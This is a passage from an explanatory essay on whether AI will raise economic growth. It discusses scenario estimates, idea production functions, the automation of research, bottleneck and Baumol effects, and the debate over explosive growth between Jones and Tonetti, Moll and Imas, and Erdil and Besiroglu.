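| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Without AI, GDP would grow by 2 percent a year and unemployment would be 3.8 percent. The TFP gain in the modest scenario is about the same as Acemoglu's estimate, but it arrives by 2030 instead of over ten years.

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. The starting values come largely from surveys and usage data, while the values for 2030 are assumptions. Field trials support productivity gains of roughly the size in the first two scenarios. The extreme scenario assumes a 123 percent gain, which is well above the trial results but below an estimate from conversations with Claude, which implies that AI makes people about five times as productive on the tasks they bring to it. Adoption is just as uncertain. Acemoglu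 had argued that it would be slow, since fewer than 1.5 percent of American businesses had invested in AI in 2019. A Census Bureau survey that Korinek and colleagues cite found that 18 percent of firms were using AI by late 2025. But the extreme scenario requires AI use on affected tasks to rise from 10 to 60 percent in three and a half years, much faster than earlier technologies spread.

### How growth reaches 15 percent

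In the extreme scenario, AI does 30 percent of all work by 2030, which is almost half of cognitive work. The task formula estimates the TFP gain by multiplying that 30 percent by labour's 60 percent share of income and by the productivity gain of 123 percent. The paper expresses the productivity gain as a logarithm, 0.80, which suits large changes better. The result is 0.30 × 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.144, or about 14 percent. The exact solution is slightly lower, at 13.4 percent, because tasks that become cheaper take up a smaller share of spending.

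Most of that gain comes at the end, because the range of tasks AI can do, how much people use it and the gain from each use all rise together, and the formula multiplies them. On the paper's adoption curves, the share of work done with AI rises from about 17 percent at the start of 2029 to 30 percent a year later. About half of the total TFP gain therefore comes in that year, when TFP grows by 7.3 percent instead of the usual 1 percent.

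Investment roughly doubles the effect on GDP growth. When AI takes over a task, capital does the work that labour used to do, so firms need far more capital, mainly computing equipment. By 2030 the capital stock is 56 percent larger than it would have been, and this adds more to GDP than the TFP gain does. Unemployment offsets some of the increase, because people displaced from office jobs don't quickly become electricians or nurses.

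The result depends on how easily the economy can build that capital. If investors supply little more of it even when returns rise, GDP in the extreme scenario is 21 percent higher by 2030 instead of 32 percent. If they supply any amount at the existing return, GDP is 43 percent higher. Acemoglu cautions that in all such estimates GDP can rise by more than people's welfare, because the extra investment comes out of consumption.

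### Why the scenarios can't show whether the growth lasts

If 15 percent growth continued, income per person would double about every five years. It wouldn't continue in the extreme scenario, because that growth comes from moving work from people to AI, and AI can take over cognitive work only once. When the paper's TFP equation and adoption curves are extended beyond 2030, AI's contribution to annual TFP growth peaks at about 7 percentage points in 2030, then falls to about 3 points in 2034 and 2 points in 2039. Even if AI eventually did all cognitive work at no cost, TFP would level off at about 2.6 times what it would have been without AI, an enormous increase in its level but not a lasting increase in its growth rate.

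The model leaves out the developments most likely to matter after 2030, so this extension is not a forecast. The model assumes no rapid progress in robotics, so people still do the physical work. Korinek and colleagues give this omission as their main reason for stopping at 2030.

The model also gives research a very small role. Research spending is a set share of GDP, so AI speeds up research mainly by making the economy richer. In the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger by 2030 than it would have been without AI. New ideas also can't improve AI, because the economists choose how much AI improves as an input to the model. They acknowledge that the model can't produce the accelerating growth found in some other work, and they consider its research effects a likely lower bound. The slowdown after 2030 therefore follows from what they left out, and the 15 percent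 growth before it isn't evidence of a permanent acceleration.

### What the method leaves out

The task formula weights each saving by what people spend on the task today, so anything that doesn't exist yet has a weight of zero. In 1970, a forecast for computers using this formula would have included savings on payroll and bookkeeping but missed online shopping and video calls. Arnon lists new products and quality changes among the limitations of his projection. Free services and AI used at home could also make people better off without adding much to GDP.

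Acemoglu's estimate also leaves out new tasks for workers, although he thinks they could raise productivity by more than all the savings on existing tasks. Earlier technologies created many new tasks. In research that Korinek and colleagues cite, new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones in the United States from 1947 to 1987, then ran at about half that rate over the next thirty years. Acemoglu omits them partly because he sees little sign that AI developers are trying to create them. He also warns that some new tasks would be harmful, such as making deepfakes or manipulative advertisements. In a deliberately speculative calculation, AI appears to raise GDP by 2 percent while lowering welfare by 0.72 percent.

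A new product or task raises the level of productivity, so an estimate that leaves it out is too low but still describes a level effect. Faster research, however, could change how quickly new products and methods arrive. Acemoglu left faster research out of his estimate because he thought AI was unlikely to produce large scientific advances within ten years, a judgment that looked safer in 2024 than it does now. Aghion and Bunel expect AI that helps to produce ideas to raise productivity growth permanently, but find the size of the effect too hard to estimate. In Korinek and colleagues' model, a one-time increase in research raises only the level of knowledge in the long run, because proportional gains become harder to find as knowledge accumulates.

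## When AI that does research raises the growth rate

In the standard models of growth, AI that speeds up research permanently raises the growth rate only under particular conditions. Many economists expect it to do so because research, unlike bookkeeping, produces new ideas every year, and everyone can use the same idea at the same time. But with a common estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find, making all research twice as productive raises the level of productivity by about 26 percent in the long run and leaves its growth rate unchanged.

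### Light bulb, dynamo and microscope

In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily and colleagues compare the light bulb, their example of a level effect, with two other inventions. The electric dynamo turned the motion of a steam engine into current for motors elsewhere in the factory, replacing the belts that had driven the machines. Factories saved energy by switching, and gained again when they rearranged production around the new system. Economists call such an invention a general-purpose technology, meaning that it spreads widely, prompts further inventions and keeps improving. The compound microscope made research itself more efficient. Baily and colleagues call tools like this "inventions of methods of invention" and include the printing press, the DNA sequencer and the corporate laboratory.

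They describe the dynamo's long boost to growth as a series of overlapping light-bulb effects. A general-purpose technology like the dynamo can keep growth high for decades, but growth falls back once the follow-on inventions run out. They argue that only the microscope has a more lasting effect, because tools that lower the cost of research yield "a sustained increase in productivity growth".

Baily and colleagues think generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope. Their best evidence for the dynamo is how fast the technology improves. The cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months through 2024. Their evidence for the microscope is less direct. Scientists hold 0.9 percent of American jobs but account for 6.4 percent of the prompts in a large sample of conversations with Claude. But many of those prompts have little to do with discovery, and tasks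 specific to scientific discovery make up only 0.9 percent of the total. AI-related patents rose by about half from 2018, but they measure research on AI rather than research done with it. An updated version, *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026), counts the companies that mention AI on conference calls in connection with research. The number jumped to about 60 a quarter in 2023.

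None of these figures shows that researchers who use AI discover more. Early drafts of the 2025 paper cited a study that appeared to show this in materials science. Baily and colleagues dropped the study after its author's institution questioned it, and wrote that credible evidence on research efficiency would be a timely contribution. The 2026 update calls the overall evidence "suggestive".

Even if AI turns out to be an excellent research tool, cheaper research won't necessarily raise the growth rate permanently. Whether it does depends on how research effort turns into new ideas.

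### From research effort to growth

Economists describe this relationship with an idea production function. Its simplest form is

Ȧ = S · A^φ

Here A is productivity, which also stands for the stock of knowledge, and Ȧ is the amount by which it rises in a year. S is research effort, which grows when there are more researchers or when each of them gets more done. The number φ (phi) describes how past discoveries affect new ones. Above zero they make new discoveries easier, and below zero they make them harder. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

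growth rate of A = S / A^(1−φ)

In a model that the economist Paul Romer published in 1990, φ is 1, so the denominator is always 1 and the growth rate equals S. Researchers get better at making discoveries in proportion to productivity, so a constant number of them can keep productivity growing at a constant rate forever. Doubling their effort doubles the growth rate permanently. *Machines of mind* argues that making innovators 20 percent more productive raises growth permanently, which is correct in this model.

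In Romer's model, growth rises with research effort. Charles Jones objected in 1995 that growth had stayed steady while research effort rose enormously, a pattern that Trammell and Korinek (2023) also describe in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*.

Jones's solution was to set φ below 1. The denominator then grows as knowledge accumulates, so research effort has to keep growing to stop the growth rate from falling. This is true even when φ is between 0 and 1, where past discoveries help researchers, because a 1 percent gain in productivity is a larger absolute increase when productivity is higher, and the help doesn't fully make up for that.

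The long-run growth rate follows from the same equation. Growth stays constant only if S grows exactly as fast as A^(1−φ), which grows 1−φ times as fast as A. Therefore

long-run growth rate of A = growth rate of S / (1−φ)

This formula includes the growth rate of research effort but not its amount. A country with ten times as many researchers ends up more productive, but its productivity doesn't grow faster in the long run. As long as people do the research, moving a larger share of the population into research can't keep increasing effort forever, and a single new tool raises it only once. Long-run growth in Jones's model therefore depends on population growth, and if the population stops growing, productivity growth eventually falls to zero.

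### Doubling research productivity once

Suppose φ is −2, so that 1−φ is 3. Research effort grows by 3 percent a year and productivity by 1 percent. AI then makes all research twice as productive in a single, permanent step, and research effort keeps growing by 3 percent a year.

Since S has doubled, productivity immediately grows twice as fast. But the faster accumulation of ideas makes further ideas harder to find, so growth slows, returning to 1 percent when A³ is twice what it would otherwise have been. Productivity is then higher by a factor of 2^(1/3), or about 1.26.

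| Years later | Productivity growth | Lead over no change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | none |
| 10 | 1.6% | 8% |
| 25 | 1.3% | 15% |
| 50 | 1.1% | 21% |
| 100 | 1.03% | 25% |
| Long run | 1.0% | 26% |

If φ were 1, growth would stay at 2 percent, and the lead would be 11 percent after ten years and 172 percent after a hundred. Over the first decade, the lead differs between the two cases by less than three percentage points. The extra growth fades much more slowly than the boost from adopting a new tool, and some of it remains after fifty years.

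If φ is −2, however, the 20 percent improvement from *Machines of mind* raises the long-run level of productivity by a factor of 1.2^(1/3), or about 6 percent, and does not change the long-run growth rate.

A higher φ makes the level effect larger. Doubling research productivity doubles the long-run level of productivity if φ is 0, quadruples it if φ is 0.5 and multiplies it about a thousandfold if φ is 0.9. The growth rate rises permanently only if φ reaches 1. Solow's complaint about constant returns to capital also applies to Romer's φ of 1, since the result depends on that exact value. But if φ is close to 1, the level effect is so large and slow that its difference from a permanent rise in growth matters little to people alive today.

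### How fast ideas get harder to find

The value of −2 is based on *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that compared the growth of research effort with the growth of productivity. Their method allows for duplicated work. Two laboratories may chase the same discovery, so twice as many researchers may make less than twice as many discoveries. To account for this, economists raise S to a power λ (lambda), which is usually below 1. The ratio λ/(1−φ), here called the return to research, is then the percentage by which productivity eventually rises when research effort rises by 1 percent.

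According to Trammell and Korinek, Bloom and colleagues put the return at about one third. With no duplication (λ = 1), that corresponds to a φ of −2. Research effort must then grow by 3 percent for every 1 percent of productivity growth. Once productivity has doubled, keeping it growing at the same rate takes eight times as much research.

Other estimates are higher. Ekerdt and Wu argue that as a larger share of the population has gone into research, the average ability of researchers has fallen, so true research effort has grown less than the number of researchers. Correcting for this raises the return to about three fifths. Returns also vary widely between industries. Semiconductor efficiency has doubled roughly every 18 months, while the industry's research workforce has grown only a fifth as fast, which implies a return of about 5. That figure is too high if chipmakers also benefited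 from discoveries in other industries.

These estimates all come from research done mainly by people. They measure what a given increase in effort has produced in the past, but AI could also change how fast effort grows or what limits it.

### Automating research faster and faster

Research consists of many tasks, such as reading papers, designing experiments, running them and checking the results. In a 2019 model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, machines do some of these tasks and people do the rest. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so those that still need people hold back the whole process. Each time a machine takes over a task, researchers can concentrate on the ones that remain.

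Suppose machines take over a constant fraction θ (theta) of the remaining human tasks every year. The same number of researchers then covers a steadily shrinking list of tasks, which has the same effect as a growing number of researchers. Jones gives the resulting long-run growth rate as

growth rate of A = (growth in researchers + θ/(1−σ)) / (1−φ)

The number σ (sigma) lies between 0 and 1 and measures how easily one research task can make up for another. If σ is 0, research goes only as fast as its slowest task.

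Suppose σ is 0, φ is −2, the number of researchers grows by 1.5 percent a year, and machines take over 1.5 percent of the remaining tasks each year. Productivity then grows by (1.5 + 1.5)/3, or 1 percent a year. If AI permanently raises the pace of automation to 4.5 percent a year, long-run growth rises to (1.5 + 4.5)/3, or 2 percent a year. AI therefore raises the growth rate, not just the level, of productivity even though φ is not 1.

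But AI raises the growth rate only if the faster pace lasts. If growth drops back to 1.5 percent after twenty years, productivity ends up about 22 percent higher than it would have been but grows at its old rate. Jones points out that computers and the internet have been automating research for decades, so AI that continues this process keeps growth at its current rate.

The result also describes a distant future in which machines do almost everything. Jones says it is unclear whether the corresponding model of production applies to modern economies, because it holds only as the automated share approaches 100 percent. If the share of today's human research tasks still done by people fell at 4.5 percent a year, it would be 41 percent after twenty years and about 1 percent after a hundred. The share never reaches zero, and if it did, human researchers would no longer limit discovery.

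### When output can buy research effort

Once machines can do every research task, a richer economy can get more research by building more machines. Research effort becomes capital, and the idea production function becomes

Ȧ = K · A^φ

In the simplest version, output is proportional to A and people reinvest a steady share of it, so capital grows in proportion to A. Substituting A for K and dividing by A gives a growth rate proportional to A^φ. If φ is above 0, growth speeds up as productivity rises. This is Roodman's equation for an economy heading toward a singularity, with φ in place of B. If growth starts at 2 percent and φ is 0.5, the singularity comes after 100 years. If automation also multiplies research effort by ten on the first day, the singularity comes after 10 years.

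Whether the loop is explosive depends on the return to research, which is the percentage rise in productivity from 1 percent more research. A 1 percent rise in productivity leads to 1 percent more research, which raises productivity again by the return. If the return is above 1, each round is larger than the last and growth is explosive, but if it is below 1, the rounds shrink and the total gain is finite. With Bloom and colleagues' figure of one third, an initial gain of 1 percent grows to a total of 1.5 percent (1 + 1/3 + 1/9 and so on).

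Complete automation of research can therefore have a small effect on long-run growth. Trammell and Korinek calculate that, at a return of one third, it raises the long-run growth rate from one third to one half of the population growth rate. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, productivity growth would rise from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year.

Growth could be very different in the decades before the economy reaches its long-run rate. Trammell and Korinek estimate that with software as capable and efficient as a human brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity had doubled about every ten months for six years. If research effort grew at this pace, a return of one third would push productivity growth toward 28 percent a year for as long as the doubling continued.

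It couldn't continue indefinitely, because spending on chips would eventually stop outgrowing the economy. But information-processing equipment accounts for less than 2 percent of American GDP, so that limit is some way off. Ten doublings would take a little over eight years and would eventually make the economy about ten times as productive as it would otherwise have been. A level effect of that size would transform the world more than most growth-rate effects that economists discuss.

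### Whether AI researchers would get better returns

The return of one third is for human researchers, and Trammell and Korinek give several reasons why automated research might do better. A laboratory that wants more human brainpower has to hire another person, who can only exchange ideas with colleagues slowly. More computing power can go into a larger, better-integrated system, which may duplicate less work. It might also find useful combinations of ideas too large for one person to keep in mind. An AI company can also run many copies of its best automated researcher, whereas a growing human workforce has to draw on less able people.

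The strongest case for high returns is in AI software. Trammell and Korinek cite a review by Eth and Davidson, which found that the computing power needed for many AI capabilities has roughly halved each year. The number of AI researchers has grown more slowly, which implies a return above 1. Research in this field also directly increases the supply of researchers, because the same chips can run twice as many copies of a program that needs half as much computing power. AI software could then improve explosively even if nobody built a better chip.

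That estimate attributes all of the progress to researchers, who also had rapidly growing computing power for experiments and borrowed from other fields. If those inputs contributed to the progress, the true return is lower and could be below 1. Trammell and Korinek present the estimate as one made before accounting for such inputs. They add that further progress may require data that only real economic activity produces, in which case millions of virtual researchers would have to wait for the rest of the economy to produce it.

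The first step, automating the research, no longer looks remote. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that AI systems already write most of the code at the companies that build them and are on track to automate most AI research and development within a few years. It considers an "intelligence explosion", in which years of progress take months or less, a serious but very uncertain possibility. Even runaway progress in AI software would be an acceleration in one industry, and the whole economy would accelerate only as far as better AI sped up other research or produced other goods.

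### Machines that also make the goods

This section has so far covered the case where people still do most of the work outside the laboratory. If AI and robots take over production as well, explosive growth is possible with a much lower return to research.

Trammell and Korinek write output as A · K^α, with the population held constant. As with the earlier multiplier, capital settles in proportion to A^(1/(1−α)), so a 1 percent rise in A now buys 1/(1−α) percent more capital. When capital also does the research, growth is explosive if

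λ/(1−α) > 1−φ

For growth to be explosive, the return to research has to exceed 1−α. If the return is one third and α has its usual value of one third, growth isn't explosive, because the return would have to exceed two thirds. With the same return, growth would be explosive if automation raised α above two thirds, which corresponds roughly to machines taking over half of what labour now contributes to production. In this formula, capital can always make up for scarce labour to some extent, so the threshold is higher if some of the remaining human tasks are indispensable.

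If machines can replace people in production completely, growth can rise sharply even without research. Output is then roughly A · K, where K is the stock of machines and A is the number of machines each one can build in a year. If each machine can build half a machine and people reinvest 40 percent of output, the stock grows by 20 percent a year before wear and tear. Solow found an economy without diminishing returns to capital implausible, but diminishing returns disappear when the machines no longer need workers. Any improvement in A then raises the growth rate itself.

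Natural resources could restore some diminishing returns, since machines can't make more land. Trammell and Korinek note that resources account for less than 5 percent of income. If their share stays at 5 percent while machines do everything else, each percentage point of TFP growth would produce 20 points of output growth, compared with 1.5 points today. With TFP growing at a steady 1 percent a year, the economy would grow by 20 percent a year, and that rate would stay constant rather than accelerate toward a singularity.

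Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production robustly raises growth, while automating research alone may or may not. This contradicts the common intuition that AI scientists would be the cause of explosive growth. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) surveys growth models and similarly finds that they generally predict explosive growth once AI can replace human labour in most or all tasks. AI scientists could still make this happen sooner by speeding up the development of capable robots. A burst of faster research that would otherwise have faded could therefore raise growth permanently.

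### Several feedback loops at once

Studying each loop separately can make explosive growth look less likely than it is. Suppose 1 percent more research eventually makes AI software 0.6 percent better and chips 0.6 percent better. Both returns are below 1, so neither loop would be explosive alone. But better software and better chips both increase the number of virtual researchers. If those researchers work on both problems, 1 percent more research leads to about 1.2 percent more research, and growth is explosive.

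Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, develop this idea for an economy in which research in each sector can make research in the others more productive. They combine this technological feedback with an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two feedbacks together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Automation strengthens both, because progress that previously required more people can then come from better technology and more money.

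In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and just 5 percent of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. This suggests that a small amount of automation outside software can be enough for a singularity when software improves very quickly. In this analysis, bottlenecks don't change the result if automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough.

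The simulation shows what follows if recent trends in AI reflect high returns to research and those returns persist, but it can't show that they will persist. A return estimated during a few years of rapid progress may fall as the easier improvements run out, and even a small change matters when the return is near the threshold of 1. With a return of 0.9, the feedback multiplies an initial gain by ten before dying out, while with a return of 1.1 it continues indefinitely.

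Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimates in *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* that better software alone has about a 50 percent chance of sustaining accelerating AI progress. Its odds for the other two loops are 65 percent for better chip technology and 80 percent for producing more chips. These rough odds are judgments about progress in AI, not GDP. The ordering is plausible because the production loop relies least on new ideas, as a factory can build more of an existing chip without discovering anything.

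### Limits that more researchers can't overcome

All of these conditions assume that growth has stayed constant because ideas got harder to find as fast as research effort rose. Other growth theories explain the constant growth differently, and under some of them AI could do little to speed it up.

Research may depend on a sequence of experiments, each of which needs the result of the one before. If so, adding researchers raises growth only up to a ceiling. In the idea production function, λ is then close to 0 and φ is close to 1. Bloom and colleagues' data can't rule this out, because they give only the ratio λ/(1−φ), not λ and φ separately. AIs doing research would bring growth to its ceiling sooner, but they would raise the ceiling only if they could also speed up the sequence, for instance by replacing a slow experiment with a fast simulation. Trammell and Korinek regard the possible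 size of that effect as speculative for now.

Shrinking profits could also limit growth. A company that invents a better process earns money from it only until a competitor invents a better one. If inventions came ever faster, each would be profitable for less time, and companies would stop investing in them. In one version of this theory by Aghion, Jones and Jones, automating part of research lowers growth. Each innovation in their model takes two stages, and AI speeds up only one of them, which shortens the monopoly that rewards success in the other.

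This limit comes from how companies get paid for inventions, so it is less firm than a shortage of researchers or experiments. Governments already pay for research that no company could profit from, and they could pay for more. A company that uses its AI to improve its next model also has a reason to keep investing, even if it can sell each improvement only briefly.

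## Bottlenecks that can turn faster growth into a one-time gain

Even if AI makes much of today's work almost free, the economy will still need everything that AI has not sped up. A hospital with instant, free paperwork needs as many nurses as before. A bottleneck is a task that is essential to output and that AI does not speed up. Enough bottlenecks can turn what would have been a lasting rise in growth into a one-time rise in the level of output. Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that economists forecast much less growth than AI researchers do, largely because economists take bottlenecks more seriously.

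### A ceiling on output

In the Cobb-Douglas function, enough of one input can always make up for a shortage of another, so infinite productivity in a single task would make output infinite. Economists who study bottlenecks use a more general equation, the constant-elasticity production function:

Y = (average of y^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here y is the amount of each task that gets done. As with research tasks, σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is 0, doing more of one task is useless without more of the others, like having extra left shoes without right ones. If σ is 1, the equation becomes the Cobb-Douglas function. Whenever σ is below 1, every task is essential, and if the amount of one task is fixed, output stays finite however much of the others gets done.

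With σ at 0.5 the exponents become −1 and the equation simplifies to

Y = 1 / (average of 1/y)

Suppose output is 1 divided by the average of 1/y, where y is each task's productivity. If every task starts with a productivity of 1, output is also 1. If half of the tasks then become infinitely productive and the rest don't change, 1/y falls to zero for the first half and stays at 1 for the other. The average is now 0.5, so output doubles to 2, and any further growth has to come from the tasks that didn't change.

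If a share s of tasks becomes free, output rises by a factor of (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)). This assumes the people who used to do those tasks produce nothing elsewhere. If they all move into the remaining tasks and do them as well as the people already there, output rises by a further factor of 1/(1−s). The table shows output as a multiple of its starting value.

| Share of tasks that become free | σ = 0.3, workers don't move | σ = 0.3, workers move | σ = 0.5, workers don't move | σ = 0.5, workers move |
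|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 27 | 10 | 100 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 72 | 20 | 400 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 720 | 100 | 10,000 |

The ceiling rises without limit as the automated share approaches 1, and most of the increase comes from the last few tasks. The effect of automating half of the economy is therefore a poor guide to the effect of automating nearly all of it.

Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply the formula to today's economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* Software accounts for about 2 percent of GDP, so making it infinitely productive would raise GDP by about 2 percent if σ is 0.5 and by less than 1 percent if σ is 0.3. They assume cognitive labour is half of all labour, or a third of GDP. Making it infinitely productive would raise GDP by 50 percent if σ is 0.5 and by about 19 percent if σ is 0.3 (the paper reports 18 percent).

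These figures assume the displaced office workers stay idle. If all of them found equally productive work in the rest of the economy, the 19 percent would become nearly 80 percent. The true figure is probably in between, since only some accountants can retrain as electricians. Either way, the gain is a level effect. A 50 percent gain spread over ten years would add about 4 percentage points to annual growth during that decade and nothing afterward.

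### Baumol's cost disease

Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that hold back output "weak links". Conversable Economist traces the idea to the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because rubber seals failed in the cold, however good its other parts were. An older name for the idea is Baumol's cost disease, which the economist William Baumol described in 1967. When some goods become much cheaper to produce, people spend a growing share of their income on the others. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) gives the example of televisions, which have become cheap while health care and child care take up more of household budgets.

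Measured growth slows when spending shifts away from fast-growing industries, because GDP growth is an average of industries' growth rates, weighted by spending. An industry that grows by 50 percent a year and receives 20 percent of spending adds 10 percentage points to GDP growth. If its prices fall so fast that it receives only 4 percent of spending, it adds only 2 points, even though it still grows by 50 percent a year. Jones writes that growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

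Computers are the best test of whether σ is below 1, because they have become much cheaper. If cheap computing could easily replace everything else, businesses would have spent a growing share of their money on it. Instead, according to Jones and Tonetti, computers' share of all income in American business rose from 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. The share fell even though computers took over many new tasks in those years, which should have raised it.

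This is good evidence that cheap computing doesn't make up for a shortage of other things, but it doesn't show which tasks AI will be able to do. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a machine can fully replace a person within a task, and σ applies only between tasks. This distinction matters for jobs that combine several tasks, such as radiology. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better. Jones notes that there are now more radiologists than before, and that they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their job. He expects the opposite for Uber drivers, since AI may take over their whole job.

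### Seventy years of automation

Jones and Tonetti also tried to measure how much automation has contributed to past growth. Their data cover American private business from 1950 to 2023, agriculture over nearly the same period, and four industries (computers, motor vehicles, retail and software) from 1987 to 2017. Official statistics give output, labour and capital for each, but nobody had recorded how many tasks machines had taken over, so they asked ChatGPT. It listed a hundred or more essential tasks for each industry, all of which people could in principle do by hand, and estimated how far machines had taken over each task in each decade.

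By this measure, machines did about a third of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. In a typical year they took over 1.7 percent of the tasks that people still did.

Handing a task to a machine adds almost nothing to productivity at first, because a firm switches when the machine becomes just as cheap as the worker. The gain comes later, because machines keep improving and people mostly don't. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines in private business improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. At that rate, machines that only matched workers when firms adopted them would be about twice as productive as those workers after twenty years. Estimates of AI's effect that count only the savings when firms first adopt it could therefore miss most of the gain.

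Jones and Tonetti then calculated what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but never taken over another task. TFP growth in private business would have been 87 percent lower. Better machines for the same tasks would soon have stopped helping, because the tasks left to people would have limited output.

The 87 percent figure depends heavily on the assumption that σ is 0.3. It falls to 57 percent if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134 percent, more than all the growth that occurred, if σ is 0.5. ChatGPT's estimates of how fast machines took over tasks matter even more. If the true speed was half what ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap between how fast machines and people improved falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and the evidence that automation drove growth largely disappears. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic" and warn that their numbers may change.

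### A slow explosion

Jones and Tonetti modeled a future in which new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and some of those tasks produce new ideas. They ran the model with two assumptions about how fast machines improve.

| | AI continues past automation | All machines improve as fast as computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' improvement over people's | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
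| Growth at the start, in 2020 | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above trend in 2060 | infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some tasks |

In one of the newer simulations that Jones presented in May 2026, growth reaches 13 percent by 2040. Its dates are too early to use as a forecast, because simulated growth was already 4.2 percent in 2020, about twice the long-run American rate. But the simulation shows that a model designed around bottlenecks can still produce explosive growth.

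In the model, growth explodes if the feedback between ideas and automation, expressed as a single number, is above 1. The number is 2.06 if all machines improve like computers and 0.95 if AI continues past trends. Even at 0.95, growth would very slowly approach 19 percent a year. In a January draft, Jones and Tonetti assumed that σ was 0.5 and put the latter figure at 1.40. Growth then exploded even if AI merely continued past trends, though the draft's formula put the date of infinite income 178 years away. Whether the same history points to an explosion therefore depends on a modest change to an uncertain number. The change makes much less difference over the next few decades. Projected income in 2060 was 19 percent above trend in the January draft and 13 percent above it in the March version.

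In the same draft, if AI also makes research 25 percent more productive in one step, income after twenty years is 22 percent above trend instead of 4 percent. The slow paths therefore depend both on bottlenecks and on AI resembling earlier automation.

### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Moll and Imas reach a similar conclusion about the next 10 to 15 years without relying on one model. They accept that AI's abilities are exploding and that standard growth theory allows the economy to explode too. But they argue that growth above 10 percent would require five assumptions to hold together:

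1. AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what AI automates, rather than on messy jobs, services they value for the human contact, or goods that need scarce physical inputs.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy economic value.
5. Technology advances explosively because AI automates research and development.

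They expect some of these to fail, so their baseline is 4 to 5 percent, still more than double the usual American rate.

The second assumption is Baumol's cost disease again. It is the hardest to get around, because the faster automated goods get cheaper, the smaller their weight in GDP becomes. The third looks more like a temporary obstacle. If AI takes people's jobs, they may have too little income to buy what it makes. But investment counts as output, so owners who spend their profits on more machines also raise GDP. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that building machines without enough customers would end in collapsing profits, like China's empty cities, but adds that governments and central banks can correct a shortage of demand.

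The fifth assumption may be unnecessary, because machines that fully replaced people in production could keep growth high without any new ideas. The fourth is stricter than it needs to be. An economy growing by 15 percent could lose a few percent to cyberattacks and still grow by more than 10 percent.

A list of five requirements also makes the outcome look less likely than it may be, because the requirements aren't independent. AI good enough to automate most work would probably also be good at research, and firms that expected such growth would be keener to invest. If each requirement had an 80 percent chance, all five would hold about a third of the time if they were independent, but more often if meeting one made the others more likely.

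Moll and Imas have bet that real GDP per person in the United States will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. The bet tests only the most extreme forecasts. Growth that peaked at 12 percent in 2032 would refute their main claim, but they would still win the bet.

### When machines can do nearly everything

The opposing argument is that bottlenecks disappear once AI can do nearly all work. *Explosive growth from AI automation*, a 2023 paper by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI, is the standard statement of this argument. If AI can replace workers, investment can increase the supply of labour as well as machines, so a shortage of workers no longer limits growth.

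Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that, at 2023 prices, hardware that can do as much computing as a human brain cost about $15,000. If software could make that hardware do the work of one average employee, an economy that saved 20 percent of its income, as Western countries often have, could expand its stock of AI workers and equipment fast enough to grow by more than 30 percent a year. Their calculation assumes no technical progress, and delays of a few years between investment and results don't change it much.

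But the $15,000 doesn't include a robot. Many of the tasks that Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing for decades are physical, such as rewiring an old building or calming a confused patient at night, and AI would need a robot to do them. In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, even an economy that saved 40 percent of its income could spend only about $40,000 on each AI worker, including its robot, and still reach 30 percent growth.

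The disagreement is therefore partly about when capable robots will arrive. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects them around 2030, and growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. It argues that σ stops mattering once the remaining bottlenecks are no longer human, and that Jones and Tonetti's slow case implies that machines won't match people at general work until the 2040s or later. Its main evidence for the early date is AI's very rapid improvement at cognitive tasks, which it expects to carry over to physical ones. That is possible, but it is a guess about robots based on progress in software. The claim about σ also goes too far, because if energy became the new bottleneck, σ would determine how much that limited output.

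The Foundation for American Innovation doubts that more AI workers would help for long. It points to Qatar, where an almost unlimited supply of migrants means that each additional worker adds very little. But Qatar added workers much faster than the other things they needed, whereas the economy Erdil and Besiroglu describe invests in equipment at the same time. The foundation also compares growth to a pizzeria that expands until its customers are sick of pizza and want hamburgers. That would limit a machine that can only make pizza, but AI that can do any job could make hamburgers too.

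### Regulation, land and human company

Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections and found none decisive, but they didn't dismiss them. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

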